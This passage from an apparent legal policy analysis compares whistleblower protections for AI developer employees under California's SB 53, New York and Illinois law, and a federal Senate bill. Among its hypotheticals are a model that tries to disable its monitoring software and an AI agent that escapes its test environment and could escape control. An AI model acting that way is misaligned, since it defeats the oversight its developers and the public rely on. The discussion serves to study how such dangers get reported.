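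Her best option would be to describe the danger as a violation, perhaps by arguing that the company's public report is misleading because it omits the result. She would need only reasonable cause to believe this, not proof. But she would also need to know what SB 53 requires and what the company has published, and many people who notice something dangerous at work don't know these things.

The Institute sees one advantage in the restriction, which is that reports should be better informed because the people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of risk. This is a reasonable argument for giving their reports more weight, but a weaker one for letting a company fire other employees for reporting. Officials can discard poor reports, and employees who fear being fired may never send useful ones.

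The interface designer could also pass her concern to the engineer, who could then report it. But the designer would still be taking a risk, because the general law protects internal reports only if they are about violations.

### Who is a covered employee?

Nobody yet knows how many employees count as "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Institute expects that a court may have to decide.

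A broad reading of the phrase includes a large share of a developer's staff, because theft of model weights can be such an incident, and anyone with some responsibility for information security is, in a sense, responsible for addressing that risk. A narrow reading includes only the safety team, or even only those members who work specifically on catastrophic risks.

The two readings would treat some typical roles as follows:

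| Role | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who tests models for help with biological weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Security engineer who guards the model weights | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Programmer who maintains the software that monitors models for deception | Covered | Doubtful |
| Manager who weighs the test results before a release | Covered | Doubtful |
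| Recruiter with no safety duties | Not covered | Not covered |

The text supports the broad reading well. "Assessing", "managing" and "addressing" are alternatives, so an employee need not do all three. The chapter's separate, wider definition of a critical safety incident would also have little purpose if the protection covered only specialists in catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks the protection probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way.

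A company would reply that the Legislature wrote "covered employee" to exclude some employees, and that "responsible for" suggests a duty the company has assigned rather than a general contribution to safety. On that view, a programmer who fixes a bug in the monitoring software is no more responsible for catastrophic risk than an electrician who wires a hospital is responsible for the surgery there.

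The broad reading seems stronger, but an employee has to decide whether to speak up before any court has ruled on it. The security engineer in the table could be right about the law and still face years of litigation to prove it. A developer could remove most of this doubt if its whistleblowing policy listed the roles it accepts as covered.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no whistleblower section. Employees of AI companies there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to all industries. Section 740 protects more people than California's specialised statute because it covers former employees and individual independent contractors who have no employees of their own.

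Section 740 also has no "covered employee" test. If the interface designer and the engineer worked in New York, both could report a substantial and specific danger to the public, and so could a freelance red-teamer the company hired directly. Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, all three could also report breaches of its safety duties as violations of law.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act gives employees across industries basic protection that does not depend on SB 315, the state's frontier AI law. Since January 2025, the act has protected good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, as well as reports of legal violations. A breach of SB 315 would violate state law, so an employee could report it under the act.

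The older general statutes in these two states therefore avoid the problem California created by dividing employees into two groups. Their disadvantage is that many of the leading developers are headquartered in California.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove much of this variation between states. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Three of the six senators are Republicans and three are Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the House version.

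The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would apply to far more employers than SB 53. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue and does not require the employer to be an AI developer. It covers anyone who pays people for work and engages in commerce, so it would extend to a start-up with a small model or a hospital that uses an AI system to diagnose patients. Its definition of an artificial system excludes ordinary commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

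The bill would also protect former employees and former contractors. An employer could not discriminate against them in the terms of their "post-employment", which could matter a great deal in an industry that pays people partly in equity. If a company excluded a former researcher from a tender offer because she had reported a danger to Congress, she could argue that it had broken this rule.

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote himself. Twenty-two groups wrote to the labour committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support the bill. They included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection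 Act*. A year later, *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker Legisletter, still showed no action after the referral.

Grassley then tried to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. They wrote that the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but the original bill already covered contractors.

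In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

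Senator John Kennedy's proposal to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems shows how easily a request can fail. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. His argument would have less force against Grassley's bill, which does not require anyone to build a model differently, but a senator can object without a good reason.

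Grassley's request did not get the bill through. Legal 500, which names no objector, described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

At the start of December, the defence bill was still a possible route for the whistleblower amendment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were still pressing to add restrictions on chip exports to the bill's final text. If the amendment does not become law with the bill, its sponsors will have to start again, because bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January.

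They will do so in a Senate where, after November's elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats and control the committees. Bernie Sanders is likely to take over the labour committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. That could help a bill about employees' rights, especially one with three Democratic sponsors. But the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would still need Republican support beyond Grassley and Hawley.

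President Trump may be a greater obstacle. In September he suggested that existing powers over technology companies were adequate, which Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took as an indication that he would not sign new rules for AI. He might see a bill about retaliation differently, since it would not restrict what companies build.

### Evaluators who work for someone else

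The federal bill would cover independent contractors, restoring much of the protection that California's late amendment removed. It may still leave out the staff of third-party evaluators such as METR, which test developers' models or investigate their incidents.

The difficulty is in the definition of "employer". Under the bill, this is a person who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for that individual's work. The effect on an evaluator depends on how the developer has arranged the testing:

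1. A developer hires a freelance biologist and pays her directly. She is an independent contractor and the developer is her employer, so it may not punish her for a protected disclosure.
2. A developer pays an evaluation company, which assigns one of its own employees to the work. The company pays her salary and is her employer. The developer pays the company but does not pay her.
3. A non-profit evaluator takes no fee, and the developer merely gives it access to a model. The non-profit is again the employer of its staff, and there may be no payment from the developer at all.

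In the second and third cases, the evaluator's own organisation could not lawfully dismiss her for reporting a danger to Congress. But the developer has more reason to retaliate than her employer does, and it can do so without having her dismissed. It might end the contract, refuse to let her work on its models, or give the next evaluation to an organisation less likely to report dangers.

The evaluator's lawyer could argue that the bill applies to the developer even though it doesn't employ her. The bill forbids "an employer" to discriminate "directly or indirectly" against "a covered individual". The developer is an employer of its own staff, and the evaluator is somebody's employee. Read literally, the wording might not require the developer to be *her* employer. The bill also prohibits blacklisting, which companies commonly do to people who don't work for them.

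The developer has the better answer, I think, on a first reading of the text as a whole.

The definition treats a company as the employer of the particular person it pays, and the ban concerns that person's terms of employment or contract work. If a developer stops sending work to an evaluation company, the evaluator's own salary and duties may stay the same, so the ban may not apply. The provision on internal reports also refers to managers at the individual's own employer, so it would not obviously protect an evaluator who took her concern to the developer's head of safety.

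An evaluation organisation might try to claim protection for itself as an independent contractor, since the bill does not expressly limit that term to human beings. That claim would fit poorly with the bill's remedies, such as reinstatement with seniority, which are clearly meant for individuals. A non-profit that charged nothing would also have to show that free access to a model, or free computing time, was "compensation".

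An amendment to the definition could close the gap by treating a developer as the employer of anyone who tests or investigates its models with its permission, whether the developer pays that person, their organisation or nobody. The amendment would also need to name the loss of a contract or of access to a model as a form of retaliation. Developers would reasonably want to be able to change evaluators for other reasons, and the bill would still let them, because it already requires that retaliation be "because of" a protected act.

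SB 53 has a wider gap because, according to the Institute, it does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or taking part in government investigations. An evaluator employed in California who reports a violation can use the general whistleblower law against her own employer, but not against the developer. Yet SB 53 requires large developers to describe the role of third-party evaluators in their risk assessments. This encourages readers to rely on outside evaluators, but the Act does not protect those evaluators if they tell the state that a developer's description is wrong.

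### Federal moves to override state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. Several recent proposals would preempt state AI laws, and they could weaken employee protections even if their sponsors do not object to whistleblowers.

The earliest of these efforts failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision intended to deter states from regulating AI for ten years (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). That December, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. It also directed them to consider withholding some federal funds from states with such laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect the next month as planned.

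Federal pressure can stop a state bill without preemption. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans from large developers and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

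In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The general whistleblower laws of California, New York and Illinois should survive a provision like this because they regulate employers of every kind.

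SB 53's employee section is more exposed because it applies only to companies that train very large models. California would argue that the section regulates how those companies treat their staff, while a developer would argue that it is part of a scheme for regulating models. In a letter opposing the draft, 203 state lawmakers predicted that the industry would use the provision to challenge state measures in court. The draft contains its own whistleblower protections, so an employee who lost the state protection might gain a federal one.

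Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is more specific. According to Broadband Breakfast, its section 9(b) would bar state obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A ban on retaliation does not fit naturally under any of these headings, so the core of SB 53's employee protection would probably survive. But it would protect fewer reports:

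- **Breaches of law.** If California could no longer require developers to publish frameworks or report incidents, failing to do so would no longer break California law, and employees would have no such violation to report. The general law also covers violations of federal statutes, so they could report breaches of any federal duties that replaced the state ones.
- **Dangers that break no law.** A covered employee's right to report a catastrophic risk depends on SB 53's definition of that term, but not on the publication duties. It should survive if courts treat the definition as separate from those duties.
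- **The internal channel.** SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process. A developer could plausibly describe this as an obligation about risk transparency and stop offering it.

By November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less stringent than its own rules, and was considering going ahead without Obernolte. That version would be much safer for employees in California, because their state's protections would stand wherever they were stronger than the federal ones.

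Senate negotiators have discussed another approach. In September, Reuters reported that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Klobuchar were working on a measure that would, among other things, block states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. If the final wording covered any law "governing" such risks, the most vulnerable part of SB 53's employee section would be its second tier, which protects reports of catastrophic risk.

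The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause on state law. A developer could obey both the federal act and SB 53 by not retaliating, so courts would have little reason to find a conflict. A California employee could then use whichever statute better suited her case. The sponsors of a preemption bill could protect employees by adding a clause that exempts state retaliation laws. The FRONTIER Act already has a similar clause for state rules that protect minors.

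## Which dangers an employee may report

A whistleblower statute protects a covered employee only if the report concerns a subject the statute lists. SB 53 and the federal bill define these subjects specifically for AI, while the older general laws do not. An employee with good evidence of a real danger may therefore have a right to report it under one of these laws but not another.

### Violations and dangers in the general laws

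*Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* covers violations of any state or federal statute and of local, state or federal rules, from unpaid taxes to securities fraud. But an employee who wants to report a danger has to connect it to a law or rule that her employer may have broken.

California makes an exception for danger at work. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice to staff at California State University, Dominguez Hills, lists unsafe working conditions alongside violations of law. The exception concerns the safety of employees, so it would cover a technician who reports a fire hazard in a data centre, but not a researcher who reports that a model endangers people outside the company.

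Section 740 of the New York Labor Law goes further, protecting an employee who reports a practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the text in force before January 2022, which, apart from health care fraud, protected only reports of an actual violation that also created such a danger. An employee who misunderstood the law could therefore lose her protection even if her mistake was understandable.

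The present wording of Section 740 protects employees who make reasonable mistakes, although employers still dispute whether a belief was reasonable. In the New York case *Cueto, Nicole vs. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), for example, the employer argued that the plaintiff could not show a reasonable belief that it had broken any law. Section 740 also covers significant harm to even a single person, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

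### Safety statements as breaches of law

SB 53 expanded what employees in California can report under section 1102.5 without changing the section's wording, because a false safety statement or a skipped test can now violate the law.

The duty to report critical safety incidents has a similar effect. If a company misses the deadline, an employee who reports the failure will also have to describe the incident, and the Institute concludes that the law protects her when she does. This gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report, because employees who hear nothing may reasonably suspect that the company has not filed one.

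Employees can report some breaches that carry no civil penalty under the Act, such as a smaller frontier developer's false statement about catastrophic risk.

However, the scope of this protection depends on the scope of the company's duties, which has several awkward results:

- **Vague promises.** A company that commits to "appropriate testing" gives its employees much less to report than one that names the tests. The law therefore gives developers some reason to write vague frameworks.
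- **Later discoveries.** The developer assesses a model when it releases it. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that it has no duty to update the assessment if it discovers a new risk afterwards. A statement that was true at launch probably does not become a violation because of what the company learns a month later.
- **Honest mistakes.** An employee does not have to disprove the company's good-faith defence before she reports a false statement, since she needs only reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation. But what she knows about her managers' thinking may weaken her case.

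The engineer with the biological test result would face this last difficulty. She knows that her managers sincerely believe the result was a fluke, so she would have to argue that their view was unreasonable. Her argument would be much stronger if she had repeated the test and got the same result.

### Dangers from a catastrophic risk

A covered employee can also report a danger that breaks no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger results from a catastrophic risk. The wording resembles New York's, but the risk must meet the full definition of catastrophic risk, including its minimum scale, its single-incident requirement and its list of routes to harm.

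Covered employees may report a danger before it causes harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists SB 53 in a table as giving no protection before harm occurs, but the statute's text does not support this. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable one, and an activity can pose a danger before anyone is hurt. The confusion probably comes from the term "critical safety incident", which mostly refers to events that have already caused harm but does not limit what these employees may report.

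The chapter covers more models than the publication rules do. Its definition of catastrophic risk applies to "foundation models", which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, however much computing was used to train them. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company does not have to publish a transparency report on that model.

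Under the Act, a risk can be catastrophic because it could cause more than $1 billion in property damage, but the employee must also believe that there is a danger to health or safety. Suppose an AI agent could steal $2 billion from banks in one night without human oversight. This would be a catastrophic risk, but a court might not regard the theft as a danger to anyone's health or safety. An employee who reported the risk might have no protection unless the company had also broken a law.

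### More than 50 people

The minimum scale has attracted the most criticism. The Institute calls it unprecedented and says it seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report to the government. The Institute also expects it to discourage employees, because AI risks are new and uncertain and the harm one might cause is very hard to calculate. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the standard arbitrary and predicts that companies will use such qualifications in court to narrow the law.

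The last complaint is exaggerated, because an employee needs only reasonable grounds for thinking that the harm could be that large, not proof of how many people would be hurt. The threshold also concerns the size of the harm, not its probability, so a small chance of a thousand deaths could qualify if a court considered the risk "foreseeable and material".

The 50-victim threshold should rarely matter for the most extreme dangers. Someone who reasonably fears that a model will help a terrorist release a contagious pathogen has little reason to expect fewer than 50 victims. The threshold matters more for medium-sized dangers, such as an AI agent that escapes its operator's control and could cause an explosion at a chemical plant with 20 workers. New York's law would protect an employee who reported that danger, while SB 53 might not.

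The single-incident requirement also excludes some larger harms. The Institute gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. If a model gave 100 unconnected poisoners expert help with a toxin, and each killed two people, 200 people would die without any one incident reaching the threshold.

The March 2025 version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), set the threshold at more than 100 people and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The Legislature later halved the number and added that requirement, which made it easier to report the risk of one large accident but harder to report the risk of many small ones.

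### The listed routes to harm

Even a danger to thousands of people qualifies only if the harm would occur in one of the ways the Act lists. The most significant omission is crime that a human directs. The Institute points out that a cyberattack, murder or theft of any scale falls outside the definition if a person tells the model to commit it. An attack on a hospital network that a model carried out under a criminal gang's close supervision would therefore not count, although an employee might consider such misuse more likely than an attack the model carried out alone.

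The March version was wider here too, listing cyberattacks without any condition about human oversight and covering other crimes by a model with "limited" human intervention. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* proposed a catch-all for any risk that met the damage threshold, whatever the mechanism, because the list left out dangers such as failures of critical infrastructure, but the Act still covers only the dangers it lists.

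The Act's exclusion for publicly accessible information could count against the engineer. Her model corrected a mistake in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the company might argue that a determined reader could find the same correction in a scientific paper. She could answer that the model did more than repeat the paper, because it identified the wrong step and explained how to fix it. The Act requires the published version to be "substantially similar" but does not specify how close that is.

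Luskin also objects to the exclusion for lawful federal government activity. She cites the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still caused deaths and serious illness. An employee who believed that a lawful military use of her company's model might kill many people could not rely on this part of SB 53. The objection is serious, although a state legislature may have good legal reasons to avoid regulating federal operations.

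### Reasonable cause and good faith

SB 53 uses two standards of belief. An employee may use a large developer's anonymous internal channel if she believes "in good faith", meaning honestly, that she has information about a danger or violation. To have a retaliation claim, she needs "reasonable cause" for that belief, which also depends on the quality of her evidence.

The Institute describes the gap this creates. An employee might sincerely believe a rumour that a model had tried to disable its monitoring software, and report it through the internal channel, as the law intends. But if the company discovered who she was and dismissed her, she might have no claim under SB 53, because a rumour may not amount to reasonable cause.

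Requiring evidence makes sense for reports to an outside authority, since a baseless accusation can harm the company, but less sense for an internal channel meant to let the company check early and uncertain concerns. The Legislature could protect good-faith use of the internal channel and keep the stricter standard for other reports.

The federal bill would protect reports about conduct that the individual "reasonably believes" is covered, a standard similar to those in SB 53 and New York's law. Luskin writes that the bill would require only good faith, which does not match its text.

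In New York, an employee needs grounds for thinking that there is a substantial and specific danger. Under SB 53, she also needs grounds for thinking that the danger could reach the required scale, in one incident, by a listed route. She may be well placed to judge whether a danger is substantial and specific but have little idea whether it meets SB 53's other conditions.

### Why California chose a high threshold

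SB 53's supporters narrowed it partly to meet the industry's objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns, including narrower definitions and several new exemptions from what counts as catastrophic risk. Wiener called the result a "light touch" bill.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, gave the Public Press two reasons for limiting the protections. He argued that if too many people had access to them, far more might use them unfairly against companies. He also took seriously the developers' wish to protect their trade secrets.

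Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to set a high threshold of harm. Reports of catastrophic risks are likely to contain some of a company's most sensitive details, such as the prompts that made a model help with a weapon, so a rule that covers only those reports does little to keep secrets inside the company. Limiting who may receive a report and what they may do with it protects secrets more directly.

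The worry about unfair claims is more persuasive. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, warned that vague terms such as "loss of control" and "no meaningful human oversight" would make it easy for an employee facing dismissal to bring a weak claim, and that the Act could become a "layoff shield". A high threshold excludes some weak claims, but it also excludes well-founded ones about smaller dangers. The reasonable-cause requirement is better suited to excluding weak claims because it depends on the employee's evidence rather than the number of possible victims.

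The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that employees should be protected because they understand the technology and can recognise risks that outsiders miss. This reasoning applies equally to a danger to 30 people. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protected workers who reported safety hazards that broke no law, although Wiener called protecting reports about lawful practices a "very bold new step".

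Ganz and Koch, who also worked on the analysis of the federal bill, make the more basic objection that SB 53 lets a developer stay silent about a specific danger in a released model until harm occurs. They argue that this shifts the moral burden to employees, who may have to risk their careers to report what the company could easily have reported. They hope Cal OES will shift the burden back by demanding detailed risk assessments. The Act may not allow this, since it requires the agency to create a way to receive companies' summaries but does not expressly let it decide what the summaries must contain.

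### Security vulnerabilities and AI violations

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not list the ways harm could occur.

An **AI security vulnerability** is a failure or lapse in security that could allow someone to acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. An employee may report one without evidence that anyone has tried to steal the technology, that the company has broken a law, or that a thief would cause harm. "Other means" should also cover an accidental leak.

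The definition concerns only the acquisition of technology, so it does not clearly cover a flaw that would let an intruder tamper with a model without copying it. The technology must also match or exceed what experts generally consider state of the art at the time. An employee could report poor security around her company's newest model, but perhaps not around last year's, even if it was still dangerous.

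An **AI violation** can take two forms. The first is any violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. Examples include a company using AI to discriminate illegally against job applicants, or lying to investors about its model. But few federal statutes deal specifically with the safety of advanced models, so many of the dangers that worry safety researchers would have to fit the second form.

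The bill protects employees who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The definition covers dangers to any number of people, whether or not a human is directing the model. However, the bill does not protect reports of such a danger unless the company has failed to respond to it appropriately.

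### The double burden

Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase about the company's response. A statute already protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and courts have interpreted those words for three decades. The phrase adds a requirement that has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Gitau and colleagues argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, with no definition of an appropriate response. A company could point to almost any measure it had taken, however superficial, and claim that the report was unprotected.

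Because the bill protects reasonable belief, an employee would have to prove only that she had good grounds for thinking the response was inadequate, not that it was. But she may know very little about the response, because managers can discuss a danger with lawyers and security staff without telling the researcher who found it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the phrase. Frontier developers search for dangerous capabilities in their models and find many that they then control. If every such finding were reportable, employees could send officials much sensitive information about problems the company was already handling well. Keeping the phrase would direct officials' attention to dangers the company had neglected and encourage employees to give their managers a chance to act.

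But the filter works badly for the first report of a danger. Suppose a researcher discovers that a model can help design a nerve agent and tells her manager the same morning. The company has not had time to respond, so it can hardly have failed to respond appropriately. Read literally, the bill might not protect her from being fired for this report unless the danger also involved a security vulnerability or a violation of federal law. The phrase would then discourage the internal reports that its defenders want.

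Congress could avoid this problem by applying the requirement only to reports outside the company. Even then, an employee facing an urgent danger would have to guess whether her company had done enough. Deleting the phrase would be simpler. Officials who received a report about a danger the company was managing well could close the file.

The bill also omits violations of state law, a significant gap while states are writing most of the rules for advanced AI. Suppose an engineer in Texas works for a San Francisco developer and discovers that the company has published a false safety report. California's Labor Code would not ordinarily govern her contract, and the federal bill would not protect her report merely because it alleged a violation of SB 53. To be protected under the bill, she would have to find a federal violation or a neglected danger in the same facts. Gitau and colleagues propose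 adding violations of state AI laws to the bill and naming state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports.

### Four reports under two laws

Four hypothetical cases show how the two texts differ in practice. In each, a covered employee of a large frontier developer in California has good evidence and reports it to an authority listed in the relevant law.

1. **A misreported evaluation.** The developer publishes a statement that it completed all the biological tests in its framework. It actually skipped half of them to meet a launch date, so nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.
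2. **An unreported incident without injury.** An AI agent escapes its test environment and runs on the company's servers for a weekend. It deceives nobody and harms nobody. The company shuts it down and tells no one outside.
3. **Weak protection of model weights.** Dozens of staff can copy the weights of the company's newest model with only a password. No one has stolen them.
4. **A lawful but risky internal deployment.** The company lets an unreleased model edit the software that monitors it. The company has followed its framework and sent the state the required summary, but a researcher has evidence that the model could disable the monitoring and escape control.

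| Case | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported evaluation | Protected: the false statement and the skipped tests both breach the Act | Uncertain: a breach of state law is not enough, so she needs a federal violation or a neglected danger |
| Unreported incident | Doubtful: the company had no duty to report it, so she must reasonably fear a future catastrophe | Protected if the fault still poses a substantial danger and the company has neglected it; doubtful if the company has fixed it |
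| Weak protection of weights | Protected if the company broke a security promise in its framework; otherwise doubtful | Protected: this is an AI security vulnerability |
| Risky internal deployment | Protected if she reasonably believes that the escape could cause harm on the required scale | Protected if she reasonably believes that the company's safeguards are an inadequate response |

In the first case, the employee can report the false statement under SB 53 without knowing what the missing tests would have found, because California requires accurate statements. The federal bill might require her to identify a specific danger, which is harder because the company avoided the tests that could have revealed one. Her best argument under that bill might be that the company also violated federal law by deceiving its investors or customers.

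The result is the opposite in the case of the weights. To report the danger under SB 53, the employee would have to predict that someone would steal the model and then use it to cause a catastrophe in one of the ways the law lists. The federal bill protects her as soon as she notices that theft is possible. The federal approach seems better, since a company can easily fix a password system before a theft but cannot recover every copy of the weights afterwards.

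In the case of the escaped agent, the employee can point to a continuing danger if the company leaves the same fault in place. Once the company repairs it, she may have nothing left to report under either law, even though regulators could learn a great deal from the incident. Requiring companies to report escapes that injure nobody would solve this problem, because concealing an escape would then be a violation that any employee in California could report.

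In the internal deployment case, the employee's strongest evidence would be a test in which the model had disabled its monitoring. Under SB 53, she would need to explain how an escape could hurt more than 50 people. Under the federal bill, the company would cite its internal review as an appropriate response, and she would have to explain why the review was inadequate. If she worked in New York, section 740 would require only reasonable grounds for believing that the deployment posed a substantial and specific danger to the public, so she would not need to give either explanation.

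## Where a report may go and who may read it

An employee's choice of whom to tell about a reportable concern affects whether the law protects her and how many people see the sensitive details. Under SB 53, she may go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. If the engineer with the biological test result used it, the process would run as follows:

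1. She describes the result without giving her name.
2. Each month, the company tells her how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the report and its response with its officers and directors. If she has accused one of them of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person, although the Act does not forbid it to.

The company needs a way to send monthly updates to an anonymous whistleblower, and its investigators can use the same channel to ask her questions. The quarterly reports make it harder for a manager to ignore a complaint without the board finding out.

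The process may be too slow for an urgent danger. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and a report that arrives just after a quarterly briefing may not reach the directors for almost three months. The company can release the model in the meantime. The engineer could tell her manager instead, which is faster and still protected, but then she would not be anonymous.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will probably be able to identify employees who use the anonymous channel, and the Act does not expressly forbid them to try. For example, only a few people may know about an unplanned test, and the company's records would show who ran it. The Institute also notes that the Act does not define a "reasonable" process. A company could assign reports to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom a report might accuse.

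An internal report keeps trade secrets within the company, but it can still spread dangerous information. The Act requires the company to share "the disclosures" with its leaders, and does not mention summaries or redactions. If a model helped with a dangerous procedure, directors need to know that it did, but they don't need to see the prompts. A careful company would keep such material in a separate file that only its biological-risk specialists could open.

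Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or write to each covered employee every year and have her acknowledge the letter. Displaying a notice doesn't require the company to decide which employees are covered, but sending letters does, so an employee who receives a letter has good evidence that she is covered.

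### Recipients outside the company

SB 53 lists California's Attorney General and "a federal authority" as the two outside recipients for reports of a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer calls to the appropriate agency.

The House text of the federal bill, published by the U.S. Congress, has a longer list of recipients that includes the appropriate regulatory official, the U.S. Attorney General, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", and any member or committee of Congress.

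| Recipient | Danger that breaks no law, under SB 53 | Violation, under California law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected | Unclear |
| Cal OES | Not protected | Protected | Unclear |
| A federal agency | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear | Protected |
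| Another state's attorney general | Not protected | Probably protected | Unclear |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Companies send Cal OES their incident reports and assessments of internal use, so its staff should be well placed to compare an employee's account with her employer's. But SB 53 does not list the agency as a recipient for reports of catastrophic risk. An employee can safely report to it only if she reasonably suspects a violation, in which case California's general law protects a report to any government agency.

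SB 53 does not define "federal authority," and the Institute warns that the term may not include members of Congress. An employee in California who wanted to alert her senator would be safer if she also sent the report to a federal agency, though her report to the senator might still be unprotected.

The federal bill does not require a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" to be federal, so an employee could argue that a state attorney general's office qualifies. Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would remove this uncertainty by naming state regulators and attorneys general.

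An employee may want advice before she reports to anyone. A lawyer can tell her which recipients are safe, but probably can't judge whether a test result is alarming. According to Gitau and colleagues, the AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion for technical questions. An insider can use it to consult independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

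### What keeps a report confidential

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or a rival company cannot obtain the engineer's report by requesting it. The exemption does not mention reports from other employees. An accountant who reports a missing safety document to the Attorney General has to rely on the records law's older exemption for complaints and investigations, which would probably protect her report. SB 53 does not govern records held by federal agencies, which fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act and its exemptions for trade secrets and law enforcement records.

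An exemption from public records law allows officials to refuse a request for a document but does not forbid them to share it. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict access to companies' internal-use assessments to staff with "a specific need to know", but it has no such rule for employees' reports. The Institute finds no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality for reports to either the Attorney General or Cal OES. The hotline is a partial exception, because section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's information confidential during their initial review.

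The Attorney General and Cal OES may also pass an employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The Act leaves the decision to them and does not require them to remove the dangerous parts first. Officials could meet the purpose of the rule by forwarding a summary and keeping the technical evidence in one place.

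### Trade secrets and lawful dangers

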